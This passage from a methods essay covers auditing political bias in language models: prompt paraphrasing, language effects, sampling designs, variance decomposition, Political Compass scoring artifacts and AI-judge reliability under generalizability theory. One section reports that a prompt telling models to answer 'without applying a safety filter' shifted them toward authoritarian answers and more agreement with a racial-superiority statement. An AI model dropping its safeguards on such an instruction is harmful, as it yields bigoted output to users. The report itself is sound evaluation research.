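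Reversals are harder to write than rewordings. One original statement is that it is good to have a strong leader who needn't bother with parliament and elections. Its reversal is that it is "crucial" to have a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to voters. Someone who distrusts all powerful leaders could reject both, and "crucial" is stronger than "good", so a model that disagrees with both statements may still be consistent. Ceron and colleagues reduced this risk by asking native speakers to change as few words as possible and by also including a plain negation with "not".

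Auditors can also check a paraphrase by comparing how it shifts different models' answers. If nearly every model moves in the same direction, the paraphrase has probably changed the question's meaning. If some move left and others right, they are more likely reacting to incidental features of the wording.

Sakhawat and colleagues varied only the line before each item because they object to rewording standard questionnaires. Designers choose each item's wording to capture a particular trait, so a new wording needs new evidence that it still does. This is a good reason to keep the original wording in any comparison with people who answered the original, but doing so leaves open whether the model's score depends on that wording. Debevc and colleagues also left this untested, since they translated the Political Compass statements but did not paraphrase them.

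### Sampling combinations

Putting all 62 statements to a model in all 134,400 ways would take more than 8 million questions per persona. Debevc and colleagues instead drew 300 combinations by Latin hypercube sampling. In this method, the auditor makes a 300-entry list for each feature, with each option filling an equal share of the entries, and shuffles each list separately. The first entries from all the lists form the first prompt, the second entries form the second, and so on.

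Each of the 14 languages then appears about 21 times, and each of the five instruction wordings appears 60 times. If the auditor picked every option at random instead, a given language could easily appear as few as 13 times or as many as 30.

The method covers each feature evenly, but not every combination of features. The 70 pairings of language and instruction wording get only about four prompts each. If one instruction failed only in Persian, the failure would be hard to detect in the sample.

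Debevc and colleagues tested eight open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. For each model, they drew 300 prompts for every combination of six persona conditions (no persona and five personas) and three levels of quantization, which means storing parameters with fewer bits to save memory. This gave 5,400 prompts per model. They applied each prompt to all 62 statements, for about 2.7 million answers across the eight models.

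### Separating answer randomness from prompt sensitivity

Let $C$ be a model's score on one pass through the questionnaire, and $s$ the prompt configuration, meaning one combination of language, wording, labels and so on. The law of total variance splits the variation in $C$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[C] = E_s\big[\mathrm{Var}[C \mid s]\big] + \mathrm{Var}_s\big(E[C \mid s]\big)$$

The first part, answer randomness, is how much the score varies when the prompt stays the same, averaged over all prompts. It comes from the run noise $e$. The second part, prompt sensitivity, is how much the model's average score varies from one prompt to another. It comes from the prompt deviations $b$.

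The law is exact because the cross term averages to zero, which is also why mean squared error splits exactly into squared bias and variance.

Suppose a model answers one question, with +1 for the right-wing answer and −1 for the left-wing one. It gives the right-wing answer 80% of the time under wording A and 40% of the time under wording B. Its average is 0.6 under A and −0.2 under B, with variances of $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$ and $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$. Answer randomness is the average of those variances, 0.80. The two averages each lie 0.4 from their midpoint of 0.2, so prompt sensitivity is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. At temperature zero, the picture changes:

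| | Right-wing answers, wording A | Right-wing answers, wording B | Answer randomness | Prompt sensitivity | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 80% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Temperature zero | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Setting the temperature to zero removes all randomness from the answers, but the total variance rises slightly because a moderate difference between the wordings becomes a complete reversal. An auditor who tried only wording A would see no variation.

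Debevc and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 for the four largest models, and the total variation stayed roughly flat. As the temperature fell, answers became less random and more sensitive to the prompt. The change was much larger in the Qwen models than in the Gemma models, which already gave nearly the same answer each time to a given prompt at ordinary settings.

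They recommend a temperature of 1, partly because, they say, it maximises the political signal, meaning the spread between personas. But in their own curves, the signal falls steadily as the temperature rises from zero. A better reason to use 1 is that it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while any other value sharpens or flattens them.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a temperature of 0.5 and four runs per language, on the grounds that deterministic answers could not be used to measure variability. Those runs measure how much the answers vary at random, but not how sensitive they are to the prompt.

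With open models, the auditor can skip the repeated runs. Debevc and colleagues read the probability the model gave each of the four answer labels, then calculated the average and variance directly. Companies that run closed chatbots often don't provide these probabilities, so the auditor has to estimate them from repeated answers.

### Which features of the prompt mattered

The Political Compass gives one economic and one social score, each from −10 to +10, with negative numbers for left-wing and libertarian positions. Language had one of the largest effects, often shifting scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. French and German moved scores about as much as Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian did, so the shifts were not confined to languages with little text online. Differences between translations may partly explain them. Instruction wording and option order also affected scores, particularly some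 social scores, while quantization had the least effect.

Nearly all of these effects were statistically significant, but with 5,400 prompts per model, even a trivial effect would be. Comparing their size with the lean itself is more useful. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a persona, so a shift of 0.8 would leave it clearly on the left, whereas the same shift could move a model at −0.5 from left to right of center.

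One of the five disclaimers, an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", had a much larger effect. In a separate English-language test where models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, it moved the social score 0.6 to 3.1 points towards the authoritarian end. On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), it raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by 1.3 on average. This disclaimer is hardly a paraphrase, because it is an instruction about how to treat the statement. An auditor who includes it should report its results separately as well as in the average.

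Faulborn and colleagues found that the opening could even affect whether a model leaned left or right. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no chatbot training, leaned moderately left under "Give your opinion on the provided statement" but strongly right under "Please respond to the provided statement". The researchers combined their ten openings with three versions of each statement (the original, the rewording and the reversal), for 30 prompt variations. With 89 statements, 11 models and three runs each, this produced 88,110 answers, mostly free text that a classifier scored.

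Models with chatbot training were steadier. Their lean varied in size but stayed on the left or near the centre. No model was clearly on the right overall. GPT-3.5's lean changed most with the prompt's opening. A single prompt might therefore have been enough to find the direction of most chatbots' lean in this study, but not its size.

### How noise passes for moderation

The Political Compass website does not publish its scoring formula. Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random sets of answers and worked out the formula from the scores. Each answer adds a fixed amount to the economic or the social score. Their version had a typical error of about 0.003 points on 50 held-out sets.

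They found that 18 statements count towards the economic score and 43 towards the social score. The remaining one, about restricting the power of multinationals to create monopolies, counts towards neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other shifts the economic score by 1.11 points on average, but the social score by 0.47.

The formula gives the score of a model that ignores the statements and always picks the first option. The quiz lists "strongly disagree" first, so this model would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, well into authoritarian territory. Agreement is left-wing for nine economic statements and right-wing for the other nine, so their effects cancel. The social statements split 12 to 31, which leaves 19 without an offset. Each of these adds about 0.235 points, which accounts for nearly the whole shift.

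The auditor can remove this effect by reversing the options in half the prompts. If "strongly agree" adds $w$ points on some statement, "strongly disagree" adds about $-w$. A model that always picks the first option then gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-w) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w) = 0$$

A model that always picks the label "A" also ends up at the exact centre of the compass, provided the auditor reverses the labels too. So does a model that answers at random.

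Balancing is still worthwhile, because an artificial +4.36 is worse than an artificial zero. But after balancing, a score near the centre can come from a moderate model or from one that ignores the statements. A larger sample makes random answers easier to mistake for moderation. On a single pass, random answers give an economic score with a standard deviation of about 2, so they can easily look left-wing or right-wing. Averaged over 300 passes, the score would usually fall within 0.2 of zero, which looks like a precise finding of neutrality.

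Changing the option order doesn't correct for a model's tendency to agree with every statement, because the model will choose "agree" wherever it appears, so the auditor also needs reversed statements. Faulborn and colleagues take agreement minus disagreement on right-wing statements, subtract the same quantity for left-wing statements, and divide by two. A model that agrees with everything scores $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$, so it too looks neutral.

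To tell moderation from noise, the auditor has to look at individual answers. Debevc and colleagues calculated how often each model chose a "strongly" option, and how often its answers pointed in the direction of its expected lean. The table gives their economic results for two Gemma models, where the expected direction is left:

| Model | Strong answers | Answers pointing left |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no persona | 79% | 50% |
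| Gemma 3 27B, no persona | 61% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B, centrist persona | 21% | 64% |
| Random answers | 50% | 50% |

The 1B model scores near the centre because its strongly left-leaning and strongly right-leaning answers cancel out. The 27B model with a centrist persona is moderate in the ordinary sense because it mostly picks the milder options, though its answers lean left more often than right.

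This complicates the finding that larger models lean further left. Without a persona, the share of economic answers pointing left rises from 50% in the smallest Gemma model to 71% in the largest, and from 55% to 67% in the Qwen models. Part of the trend may be due to larger models responding to the content of the statements.

Suppose a model answers half the questions at random, with an average score of zero, and responds to the content of the statement in the other half, with an average of −0.40. Its overall average is −0.20, and collecting more data of the same kind will make that estimate more precise without revealing the −0.40. If the quiz format causes the random answers, users who ask about politics in their own words may see the stronger lean.

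### Why stable answers can still mislead

One way to make wording matter less is to show the model a partly completed questionnaire, as Haller and colleagues did. Their prompt contains 60 political questions with the answers of one member of the Swiss parliament, and the model predicts that person's answer to the next question. They repeat this for 192 members and measure bias as the gap between the average prediction and the members' real answers.

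An automated procedure generated 50 paraphrases of each of seven target questions. The table shows the standard deviation of the bias score across paraphrases, in percentage points. All the models in the table had chatbot training.

| Model | No examples | Examples with random answers | Examples with real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
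| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

Adding examples to the prompt made every model more stable, but for several models, examples with random answers worked about as well as examples with real ones. Those models may have learned little from the examples except that they should answer yes or no. The random answers often changed the bias score, and in a few cases reversed the direction of the bias. The last example before the target question influenced the results especially strongly. Examples therefore reduce random error but can introduce a method effect.

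With real examples, the base version of OLMo had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the lowest in the study, because it predicted "no" for every person and every question. The researchers could not infer anything about its politics from these stable answers.

Debevc and colleagues saw a milder version when they let the Qwen models reason before answering. The spread of social scores between prompts fell by almost half, but economic scores also moved 0.33 points to the left on average. The reasoning mode also used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not fully explain these changes.

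Ceron and colleagues took a stricter approach in 2024 by discarding unstable answers. For each statement, a model had to give a clear majority answer over 30 runs. (A fair coin flipped 30 times gives a split of 21 to 9 or more uneven only about 4% of the time.) The answer also had to stay the same when the statement was paraphrased or the answer options were swapped, and reverse when the statement was negated or replaced with its opposite. They measured the model's politics only on the statements that passed every test. Larger models passed more often, while models without chatbot training gave no reliable answers.

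Scoring only the statements on which a model's answers are reliable guards well against mistaking noise for a position, but it changes which statements the score covers. Suppose a model has a reliable position on 40 of 100 statements, averaging −0.50, and its answers to the other 60 average zero. Its slant is −0.50 on the reliable statements and −0.20 on all of them. Two models may also pass the reliability test on different statements, in which case their scores cover different questions. The auditor should report both averages and the share of statements that passed.

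### Why two audits reached opposite conclusions

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how much prompts affect political scores. In January, Sakhawat and colleagues reported that differences between models explained more than 90% of the variance in scores, and prompt wording less than 2%. In July, *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) reported that the prompt explained 88% of the variance on economic questions and 93% on social ones, and differences between models less than 3%.

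The two studies had very different designs. The January audit covered 26 models, but most of them only answered the same prompt ten times. Its figures on wording come from seven models and the ten near-identical opening lines. The July study also used seven models. It asked each one 70 questions, ten times with a baseline prompt and ten times with each of 12 political personas, for a total of 63,700 answers. The personas ranged from moderate to radical and went into the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company or developer gives a chatbot. A persona tells the model which views to hold, so a model that follows instructions should change its answers.

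Bućan and colleagues offer this explanation themselves, noting that the January audit varied the wording and kept the persona fixed, while theirs varied the persona and kept the wording fixed. The published numbers allow a rough test because both studies used the 8Values quiz, whose economic scale runs from 0 (right) to 100 (left). In the January data, the 26 models' averages lie between 48 and 76, with a variance of about 39. In July, the most extreme left-wing persona moved the models to within about 8 points of the left end, and the most extreme right-wing persona moved them to within about 11 points of the right end. Those positions are about 81 points apart, and two equally common values that far apart have a variance of $(81/2)^2 \approx 1{,}640$.

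If the January models adopted these two personas and stayed as far apart from each other as before, model identity would explain $39/(39 + 1{,}640)$, or about 2% of the variance. Bućan and colleagues measured 2.5%. The match is partly luck, since their study had 13 conditions and different models. But the calculation shows that differences between models can account for most of the variance in one design and almost none in the other, even if the models don't change.

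The variance between models also depends on which models are included. On the Political Compass, one of the January study's seven models, Grok 4.1 Fast, had an economic score of +3.0, while the others ranged from −2.5 to −6.3. Grok accounts for 73% of the squared differences from the group's average. Without it, the variance between models would fall from 8.4 to 1.5. The models' share of the total variance would still be about 96%, because scores varied so little with wording.

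The ten opening lines may have been too similar to be a good test of paraphrase variance. Gemini 2.5 Flash's economic score had a standard deviation of 0.23 across the ten lines, but 0.72 across ten repeats of a single prompt. Changing the line seems to have added no variation beyond the usual differences between runs.

Bućan and colleagues accept that their personas guaranteed the prompt a large share of the variance, but argue that the models' small share is a real finding, because a model that resisted the personas would have increased it. They are right that none of the seven models did, but the percentage depends on how extreme the personas were, and milder ones would have given the models a larger share. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varied the model's persona together with the user's identity and opinions, and found that the persona explained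 only 21% to 25% of the variance for three of the five models, and less for the other two.

Averaging over questions also hides much of the answers' sensitivity to wording. In Haller and colleagues' tests without examples, a paraphrase typically moved the answer to one question by 23 to 37 percentage points. If an auditor paraphrased 62 questions independently and each answer moved by about 25 points, the average would move by only $25/\sqrt{62} \approx 3$ points. But an instruction that appears before every question can push all the answers the same way, and adding questions won't average that out.

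An auditor can avoid most of this confusion by reporting standard deviations in points on the scale, as in "language typically moved the score by 0.5 to 0.8 points." That statement means the same thing whichever other models and prompts were in the study, unlike "language explained 10% of the variance."

A share of variance also does not measure a lean that all the models have in common. If seven models all scored exactly 15 points left of centre, model identity would explain none of the variance, even though every model leaned left. In the July study, six of the seven models were on the economic left without a persona, so they had further to move right than left. This helps explain why the extreme right-wing persona moved models by 52 points on average and the left-wing one by only 38. The difference is therefore not good evidence that models are easier to push to the right.

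## Choosing how many questions, prompts, judges and runs

An auditor with a fixed budget can add questions, wordings, judges or repeats, and each reduces a different part of the random error. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for educational testing in 1972, helps the auditor choose between them. The auditor first runs a small pilot in which every judge scores the answers to every question in every wording, and estimates how much variance the questions, wordings and judges each add. The auditor can then use those estimates to project the standard error of any larger design before running it.

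### Estimating the variance components

Start with a single judge that stays the same throughout. The score of item $i$ under variant $j$ on run $r$ is

$$Y_{ijr} = \mu + a_i + v_j + w_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the long-run average, the sum of the reference standard, the slant and the method effect. The item deviation $a_i$ and the run noise $e_{ijr}$ are the same as before. The old prompt deviation $b_{ij}$ is now the sum of the variant effect $v_j$, which is the shift that wording $j$ gives to every item, and $w_{ij}$, which is the extra shift it gives to item $i$ alone.

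Statisticians call $w_{ij}$ an interaction, because the effect of the wording depends on the item. If an instruction moves every answer 0.1 to the right, the whole shift is counted in $v$. If it moves answers about tax to the right and answers about policing equally far to the left, $v$ is zero and the shifts are counted in $w$. Adding items averages out $w$ but does not reduce $v$.

Suppose the variances of these four terms are 0.09 for items, 0.01 for variants, 0.05 for the interaction and 0.10 for runs. The auditor doesn't know these values and runs a pilot to estimate them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) suggests at least 30 items, 3 variants and 5 runs, so the smallest pilot takes 450 calls. For each source, the auditor calculates a mean square, which is the sum of squared deviations divided by the degrees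 of freedom. The table shows the expected value of each mean square in a pilot with $N$ items, $V$ variants and $R$ runs.

| Source | What the mean square contains | Value | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | $\sigma^2_{run}$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Item × variant | $\sigma^2_{run} + R\sigma^2_{int}$ | 0.35 | (0.35 − 0.10)/5 = 0.05 |
| Variants | $\sigma^2_{run} + R\sigma^2_{int} + NR\sigma^2_{variant}$ | 1.85 | (1.85 − 0.35)/150 = 0.01 |
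| Items | $\sigma^2_{run} + R\sigma^2_{int} + VR\sigma^2_{item}$ | 1.70 | (1.70 − 0.35)/15 = 0.09 |

Repeated runs of the same prompt differ only through run noise, so the variance among them estimates that component directly. Every other mean square also contains noise from the sources above it in the table, and the auditor subtracts that noise. Most people fit the same model with standard software, which also handles missing answers.

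The pilot needs repeats because of the second row. With one run per prompt there is no "runs" row, and the item × variant mean square is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The auditor can't tell how much of that is luck rather than a stable reaction to the wording. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) makes this point about benchmarks scored by AI judges, and uses three runs for that reason. A single-run audit can still have a correct standard error, because with $R = 1$ both parts shrink at the same rate, but the auditor won't know whether repeats would have helped.

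Each repeat also has to be a new response from the model. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models stored and reused replies, so 99.8% of the repeated cells initially came back as exact copies and run noise appeared to be zero. Anand caught the problem because every response carried an identifier.

The variant component is the hardest to estimate. With only three variants and normally distributed effects, the estimate of a true value of 0.01 would fall between slightly below zero and 0.043 in 95% of pilots. In Messing's simulations, the average error with three variants was under 4%, but an estimator that is right on average can still be far off in any one pilot. An auditor who got an estimate of zero would conclude that one wording is enough. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for researchers who use language models as raters, recommends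 six to ten wordings, which seems a better minimum for a political audit.

### Spending 2,000 calls

The average of all the scores has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{item}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{variant}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{int}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{run}}{NVR}$$

Each component sits above the number of separate draws the auditor makes from it. An audit with 40 items, 10 variants and 5 runs draws 40 items, 10 variants, 400 item-variant pairs and 2,000 runs. Its variance is

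$$\frac{0.09}{40} + \frac{0.01}{10} + \frac{0.05}{400} + \frac{0.10}{2{,}000} = 0.003425$$

and its standard error is the square root, 0.059. Here are four ways to spend the same 2,000 calls:

| Items × variants × runs | From items | From variants | From interaction | From runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 1 × 50 | 0.00225 | 0.01000 | 0.00125 | 0.00005 | 0.116 |
| 2,000 × 1 × 1 | 0.00005 | 0.01000 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 | 0.101 |
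| 40 × 10 × 5 | 0.00225 | 0.00100 | 0.00013 | 0.00005 | 0.059 |
| 100 × 20 × 1 | 0.00090 | 0.00050 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 | 0.038 |

Treating all 2,000 scores as independent gives a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{2{,}000} = 0.011$ for every row, where 0.5 is the square root of the four components' sum, 0.25. If the average in the 40 × 1 × 50 audit is −0.10, the naive 95% interval runs from −0.12 to −0.08, which would suggest a clear left lean. The correct interval runs from −0.33 to +0.13, which includes zero.

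A more careful auditor would average the answers to each question and calculate the standard error from the 40 averages. For the 40 × 1 × 50 audit this gives about 0.060, still only half the true figure. The one wording shifts all 40 averages by the same amount, so the shift doesn't affect the spread between them.

An audit that asks 2,000 different questions in a single wording estimates the average less precisely than one that asks 40 questions in ten wordings. Differences in wording contribute only 4% of the variance of a single answer, but they contribute most of the variance of the average in the audits with one wording. This is easy to miss when a study reports prompt wording as "2% of the variance".

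With one run per prompt and a fixed number of calls, $NV$ is fixed, so only the first two terms depend on how the auditor splits the budget. Their product is fixed too, which means their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$\frac{N}{V} = \frac{\sigma^2_{item}}{\sigma^2_{variant}} = \frac{0.09}{0.01} = 9$$

For 2,000 calls, this gives about 134 items and 15 variants. The standard error again rounds to 0.038, so an auditor who gets the split roughly right loses almost no precision.

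If questions are plentiful, the full audit doesn't need to pair every instruction with every question. An auditor with 2,000 questions could divide them at random among 20 instructions, 100 questions each. Each call then uses a new question, and the standard error falls to 0.025. A collection like the 1,221 congressional bills of Aldahoul and colleagues is large enough for something close to this design, but the 62 statements of the Political Compass are too few.

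The variants in this example are instructions that apply to every item. If the auditor instead rewords each statement separately, the items share no $v_j$, and adding items reduces all of the wording variance.

### When the questions are the whole target

So far the 40 items have stood for a larger population of political questions. But an auditor may only want to know how a model scores on these 40, perhaps because they make up a well-known quiz. Then the model's unusually left-wing answer to question 7 is part of the result, and the item term drops out of the formula:

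| Design | Items are a sample | Items are the whole target |
|---|---|---|
| 40 × 1 × 50 | 0.116 | 0.106 |
| 40 × 10 × 5 | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| 40 × 50 × 1 | 0.050 | 0.017 |

Going from 10 variants to 50 halves the standard error for the quiz itself, but barely reduces it for the wider population of questions because the 40 items limit precision.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draw the same distinction for tests with right answers in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), which NIST summarises in *New Report*. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across all similar questions. They analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized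 accuracy, because the intervals for generalized accuracy also have to account for chance variation in which questions the test contains.

Neither target is more correct, but they support different claims. "The model scores −3 on the Political Compass" describes its answers to a fixed set of questions, while "the model leans left" generalizes to a larger population of questions. Even the wider interval covers only questions like those in the test. If all 40 items are about economics, no standard error calculated from them accounts for the missing questions on abortion.

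Statisticians call a factor random if the levels in the study stand for a larger population, and fixed if those levels are the only ones the conclusion covers. Prompt variants are usually random, because the conclusion is meant to apply beyond the particular instructions tested. Messing treats temperature as fixed, because 0 and 1 are deliberate settings that make a model behave differently, and it makes little sense to regard them as random draws from a population of temperatures.

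### Adding judges

A judge can be fixed or random, and the choice affects the standard error more than almost anything else. The calculations above assume one fixed judge, so they describe the average score that this judge would give. If the auditor instead wants the score that an average competent judge would give, the variance gains at least two more terms:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{judge}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{item \times judge}}{NK}$$

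where $K$ is the number of judges. The judge variance describes how far judges differ in their overall average, and the interaction describes their disagreements about particular items.

Suppose judges' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, so the judge variance is 0.01. The best audit in the table then has a standard error of at least $\sqrt{0.001475 + 0.01} = 0.107$ instead of 0.038. Three judges scoring the same answers would reduce it to about 0.07. Treating the judge as fixed removes the judge variance from the standard error, but the judge's offset remains in the score as part of the method effect.

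Kishore illustrates this with simulated ratings. Three models score 120 written requests under four versions of the instructions, five times each, for 7,200 ratings. The aim is to tell the requests apart, so differences between them are signal, whereas in an estimate of average slant, differences between items are a source of error. Kishore measures success with the generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in the final scores that comes from real differences between the requests. With four versions of the instructions, three models and one run, the coefficient is 0.93 if the three models stand for all capable models. The same ratings give 0.98 if the claim is limited to those three models.

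The simulation also shows that high agreement between repeated runs can be misleading. For each combination of prompt and model, agreement between runs was between 0.91 and 0.94, which most researchers would call excellent. But the coefficient for one run of one combination was only 0.74. Five runs of that combination raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Because Kishore chose the variances, these numbers illustrate the method and are not evidence about real models.

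### Comparing models, and when more questions stop helping

An auditor who compares two models on the same items and wordings needs less data than the formula for one model suggests. Some questions draw left-wing answers from almost any model, and this shared part of the item variance cancels when the auditor subtracts one model's score from the other's. Any wording effect the models share also cancels.

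Suppose that 0.06 of the 0.09 item variance and 0.006 of the 0.01 variant variance are common to both models, and that everything else is specific to each. The difference between their averages in the 40 × 10 × 5 audit has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.03}{40} + \frac{0.004}{10} + \frac{0.05}{400} + \frac{0.10}{2{,}000}\right)} = 0.051$$

With separate samples of items and wordings for each model, it would be 0.083.

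A judge's overall offset cancels too, but a judge may also treat models differently. One judge might read Grok's answers as further right than other judges do, for instance, and that extra shift would be in every one of Grok's scores. Writing $\sigma^2_{model}$ for the true variance between models, the generalizability coefficient with one judge and an unlimited number of questions is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{model}}{\sigma^2_{model} + \sigma^2_{model \times judge}}$$

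The expression no longer depends on the number of questions. If the variance in how the judge treats different models is half the variance between the models themselves, the coefficient cannot exceed $1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67$, however many questions are added.

Anand measured this ceiling on general chatbot benchmarks, using about 350,000 judgments. Nine AI judges scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench questions, the ceiling for a single judge was 0.60, below the conventional target of 0.8. Reaching 0.8 with 30 questions would take 25 judges.

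Those nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models as judges, the ceiling rose to 0.798 and the number of judges needed fell to five. On the other three sets of questions, one current judge could reach 0.8. The algebra implies that a ceiling exists, but its height depends on which judges the auditor accepts.

The scoring instructions also matter. When Anand replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own, which has a longer scale and some reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80 for the same questions, systems and judges. The number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. In a smaller test, asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to about 0.99, although the answer shown first then won 8.6 percentage points more often. Auditors should probably try improving the rubric before paying for a large panel.

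Anand also worked out the best way to split a budget of judge calls on MT-Bench. The best split was 30 questions and four judges for 120 calls, and 108 questions and ten judges for 1,080. A single run was best at every budget, as in the 2,000-call example.

### What Messing found in real data

Messing applies generalizability theory to language models under the name "total evaluation error" and tests it on several tasks, including the safety benchmark AILuminate. For that benchmark, three AI judges decided whether 141 answers from four chatbots were safe. Each judge rated every answer eight times under each combination of five prompt variants and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls.

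The interaction between answer and judge was the largest component, at 44% of the variance. The judges mostly agreed on the overall share of safe answers but disagreed about which ones were unsafe. Prompt wording accounted for about 4%, nearly all of it through interaction with particular answers. Doubling the number of answers would reduce the variance of the overall average by 39%, while using one judge instead of three would roughly double that variance.

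A second task is closer to a political audit. Four chatbots wrote 150 answers to prompts on five dimensions of ideology, and three judges rated how conservative each answer was, from 1 to 5. In a separate test, the judges chose between two answers at a time. Each test took 54,000 calls.

| Component | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Choices between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between items | 72.4% | 13.1% |
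| Item × judge | 12.8% | 29.7% |
| Judge's overall offset | 1.7% | 20.7% |
| Item × prompt | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| Run noise | 9.1% | 31.4% |

For the ratings, the main effect of prompt wording was under 0.5%.

Messing compared his standard errors with naive ones calculated from the item averages under a single prompt, judge and temperature. The naive standard errors were 43% too small for the safety data and 41% too small for the ideology ratings. The naive 95% intervals contained the average over all configurations only 80% of the time for safety and 49% for ideology, compared with 93% for his corrected intervals.

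Judges' offsets made up only 1.7% of the variance of a single rating, but their share is much larger when one judge's ratings are averaged over many items. This helps explain why the ideology intervals did so badly. On Messing's figures, the item component is about 0.88 and the judge component about 0.021. Averaging over 150 items shrinks the item component to 0.006 but leaves the judge component unchanged, so for an auditor with one judge, the judge's offset adds more than three times as much variance to the average as the items do. Messing projects that committing to one judge would raise the variance by only 23%, but the projection leaves out this offset because he treats judges as fixed.

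The judges disagreed even more when they compared answers in pairs. One picked the first answer 5% to 15% of the time, another 22% to 34% and the third 55% to 71%, partly because some tended to prefer whichever answer came second. Messing calls the overall average a mean of "three incompatible answers" and doesn't give an interval for it. This is right, because a wider interval would not make the average meaningful.

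Naive intervals became less reliable as the number of comparisons grew. Messing drew samples from 4,676 chatbot comparisons that AI judges had scored, and checked how often a naive interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts. It did so about 95% of the time with 100 comparisons but only 79% of the time with 2,000, because the interval narrowed around the result for that one judge and prompt.

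### Why components don't transfer between tasks

Using components from a published study instead of running a pilot is risky, because results can depend heavily on the response format. The two columns of the ideology table show very different results for the same judges and topics under different response formats.

The shares of variance also depend on the choice of judges. On 24 of the safety items, the interaction between item and judge made up 24% of the variance with the original three judges and 61% with three more advanced ones. Lopsided answers affect the shares too. In the safety data, 94% of judgments were "safe", and the interaction's share rose from 44% to 87% when Messing refitted the model on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

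Political auditors should be more reluctant to borrow Messing's estimates for prompt wording than those for any other component. A language model wrote his paraphrases, and he notes that they may be more alike than those different researchers would write, so his estimates are a lower bound. In political tests, changing the prompt's language or opening instruction has changed scores much more. His finding that wording hardly matters is useful to someone choosing between five similar instructions for a safety judge, but it is poor evidence that a political questionnaire needs only one wording.

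Variance components can also differ between models. In Messing's simulations, an auditor who applied the components from a low-noise model to a noisier one misjudged the variance by more than half. The top recommendation, such as "add items", was still correct about nine times in ten. A pilot on a different model may therefore be good enough for deciding what to add, but not for calculating a confidence interval.

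### Errors that every condition shares

Suppose the questionnaire shifts every answer 0.15 to the left, whatever the item, wording, judge or run. The average falls by 0.15, but the differences between scores don't change, so neither do the four mean squares in the pilot. The auditor would estimate the same variance components and report the same standard errors.

With that method effect, the root mean square error is 0.161 for the 40 × 10 × 5 audit and 0.155 for the 100 × 20 × 1 audit, which is only 4% lower.

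An error that all raters share can make their scores look more reliable. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all the simulated AI raters but not into the human ones. Every model gave longer responses higher scores under every prompt, which increased the variance between responses and so raised the generalizability coefficient. The average AI score also correlated at 0.88 with the average human score, well above the usual standard. The preference showed up only when Kishore checked whether the difference between AI and human scores grew with length, which requires having human ratings and already suspecting that length matters.

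Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found something similar in real data. They had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary school maths lessons, then compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with how much the pupils learned. The models agreed with each other more than with the observers. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in the models' errors, and combining the models made the ratings a worse guide to learning. Hardy and Kim suspect that the models share errors because they trained on similar text. Pupils' progress is a noisy measure, but noise alone would not explain why combining the models made the ratings worse.

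Disagreement between AI verdicts is sometimes a good guide to error. In another of Messing's tests, AI judges decided which country each of 50 chatbot answers favoured, and he compared their verdicts with the majority vote of nine people. The AI verdicts matched the human majority every time on the third of answers where they varied least across prompts, judges and temperatures, but only 55% of the time on the third where they varied most. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised overall accuracy from 76% to 80%. So the judges' errors in that task were mostly on answers they disagreed about, whereas Hardy and Kim's models often agreed and were wrong. An auditor with only the AI ratings could not have told which situation applied, and would have needed people's ratings or some other outside measure.

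## Detecting biased questions with item response methods

A question can distort an audit for some models but not others. Suppose a developer trains its models never to criticise AI companies. Their responses to a statement such as "the government should regulate AI companies more strictly" will be further to the right than their other answers would predict, so the developer's average score will depend partly on how many such statements the test contains. Test designers have spent about fifty years developing ways to find such questions, mostly to check whether exams are unfair to some groups of pupils.

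### Item response theory

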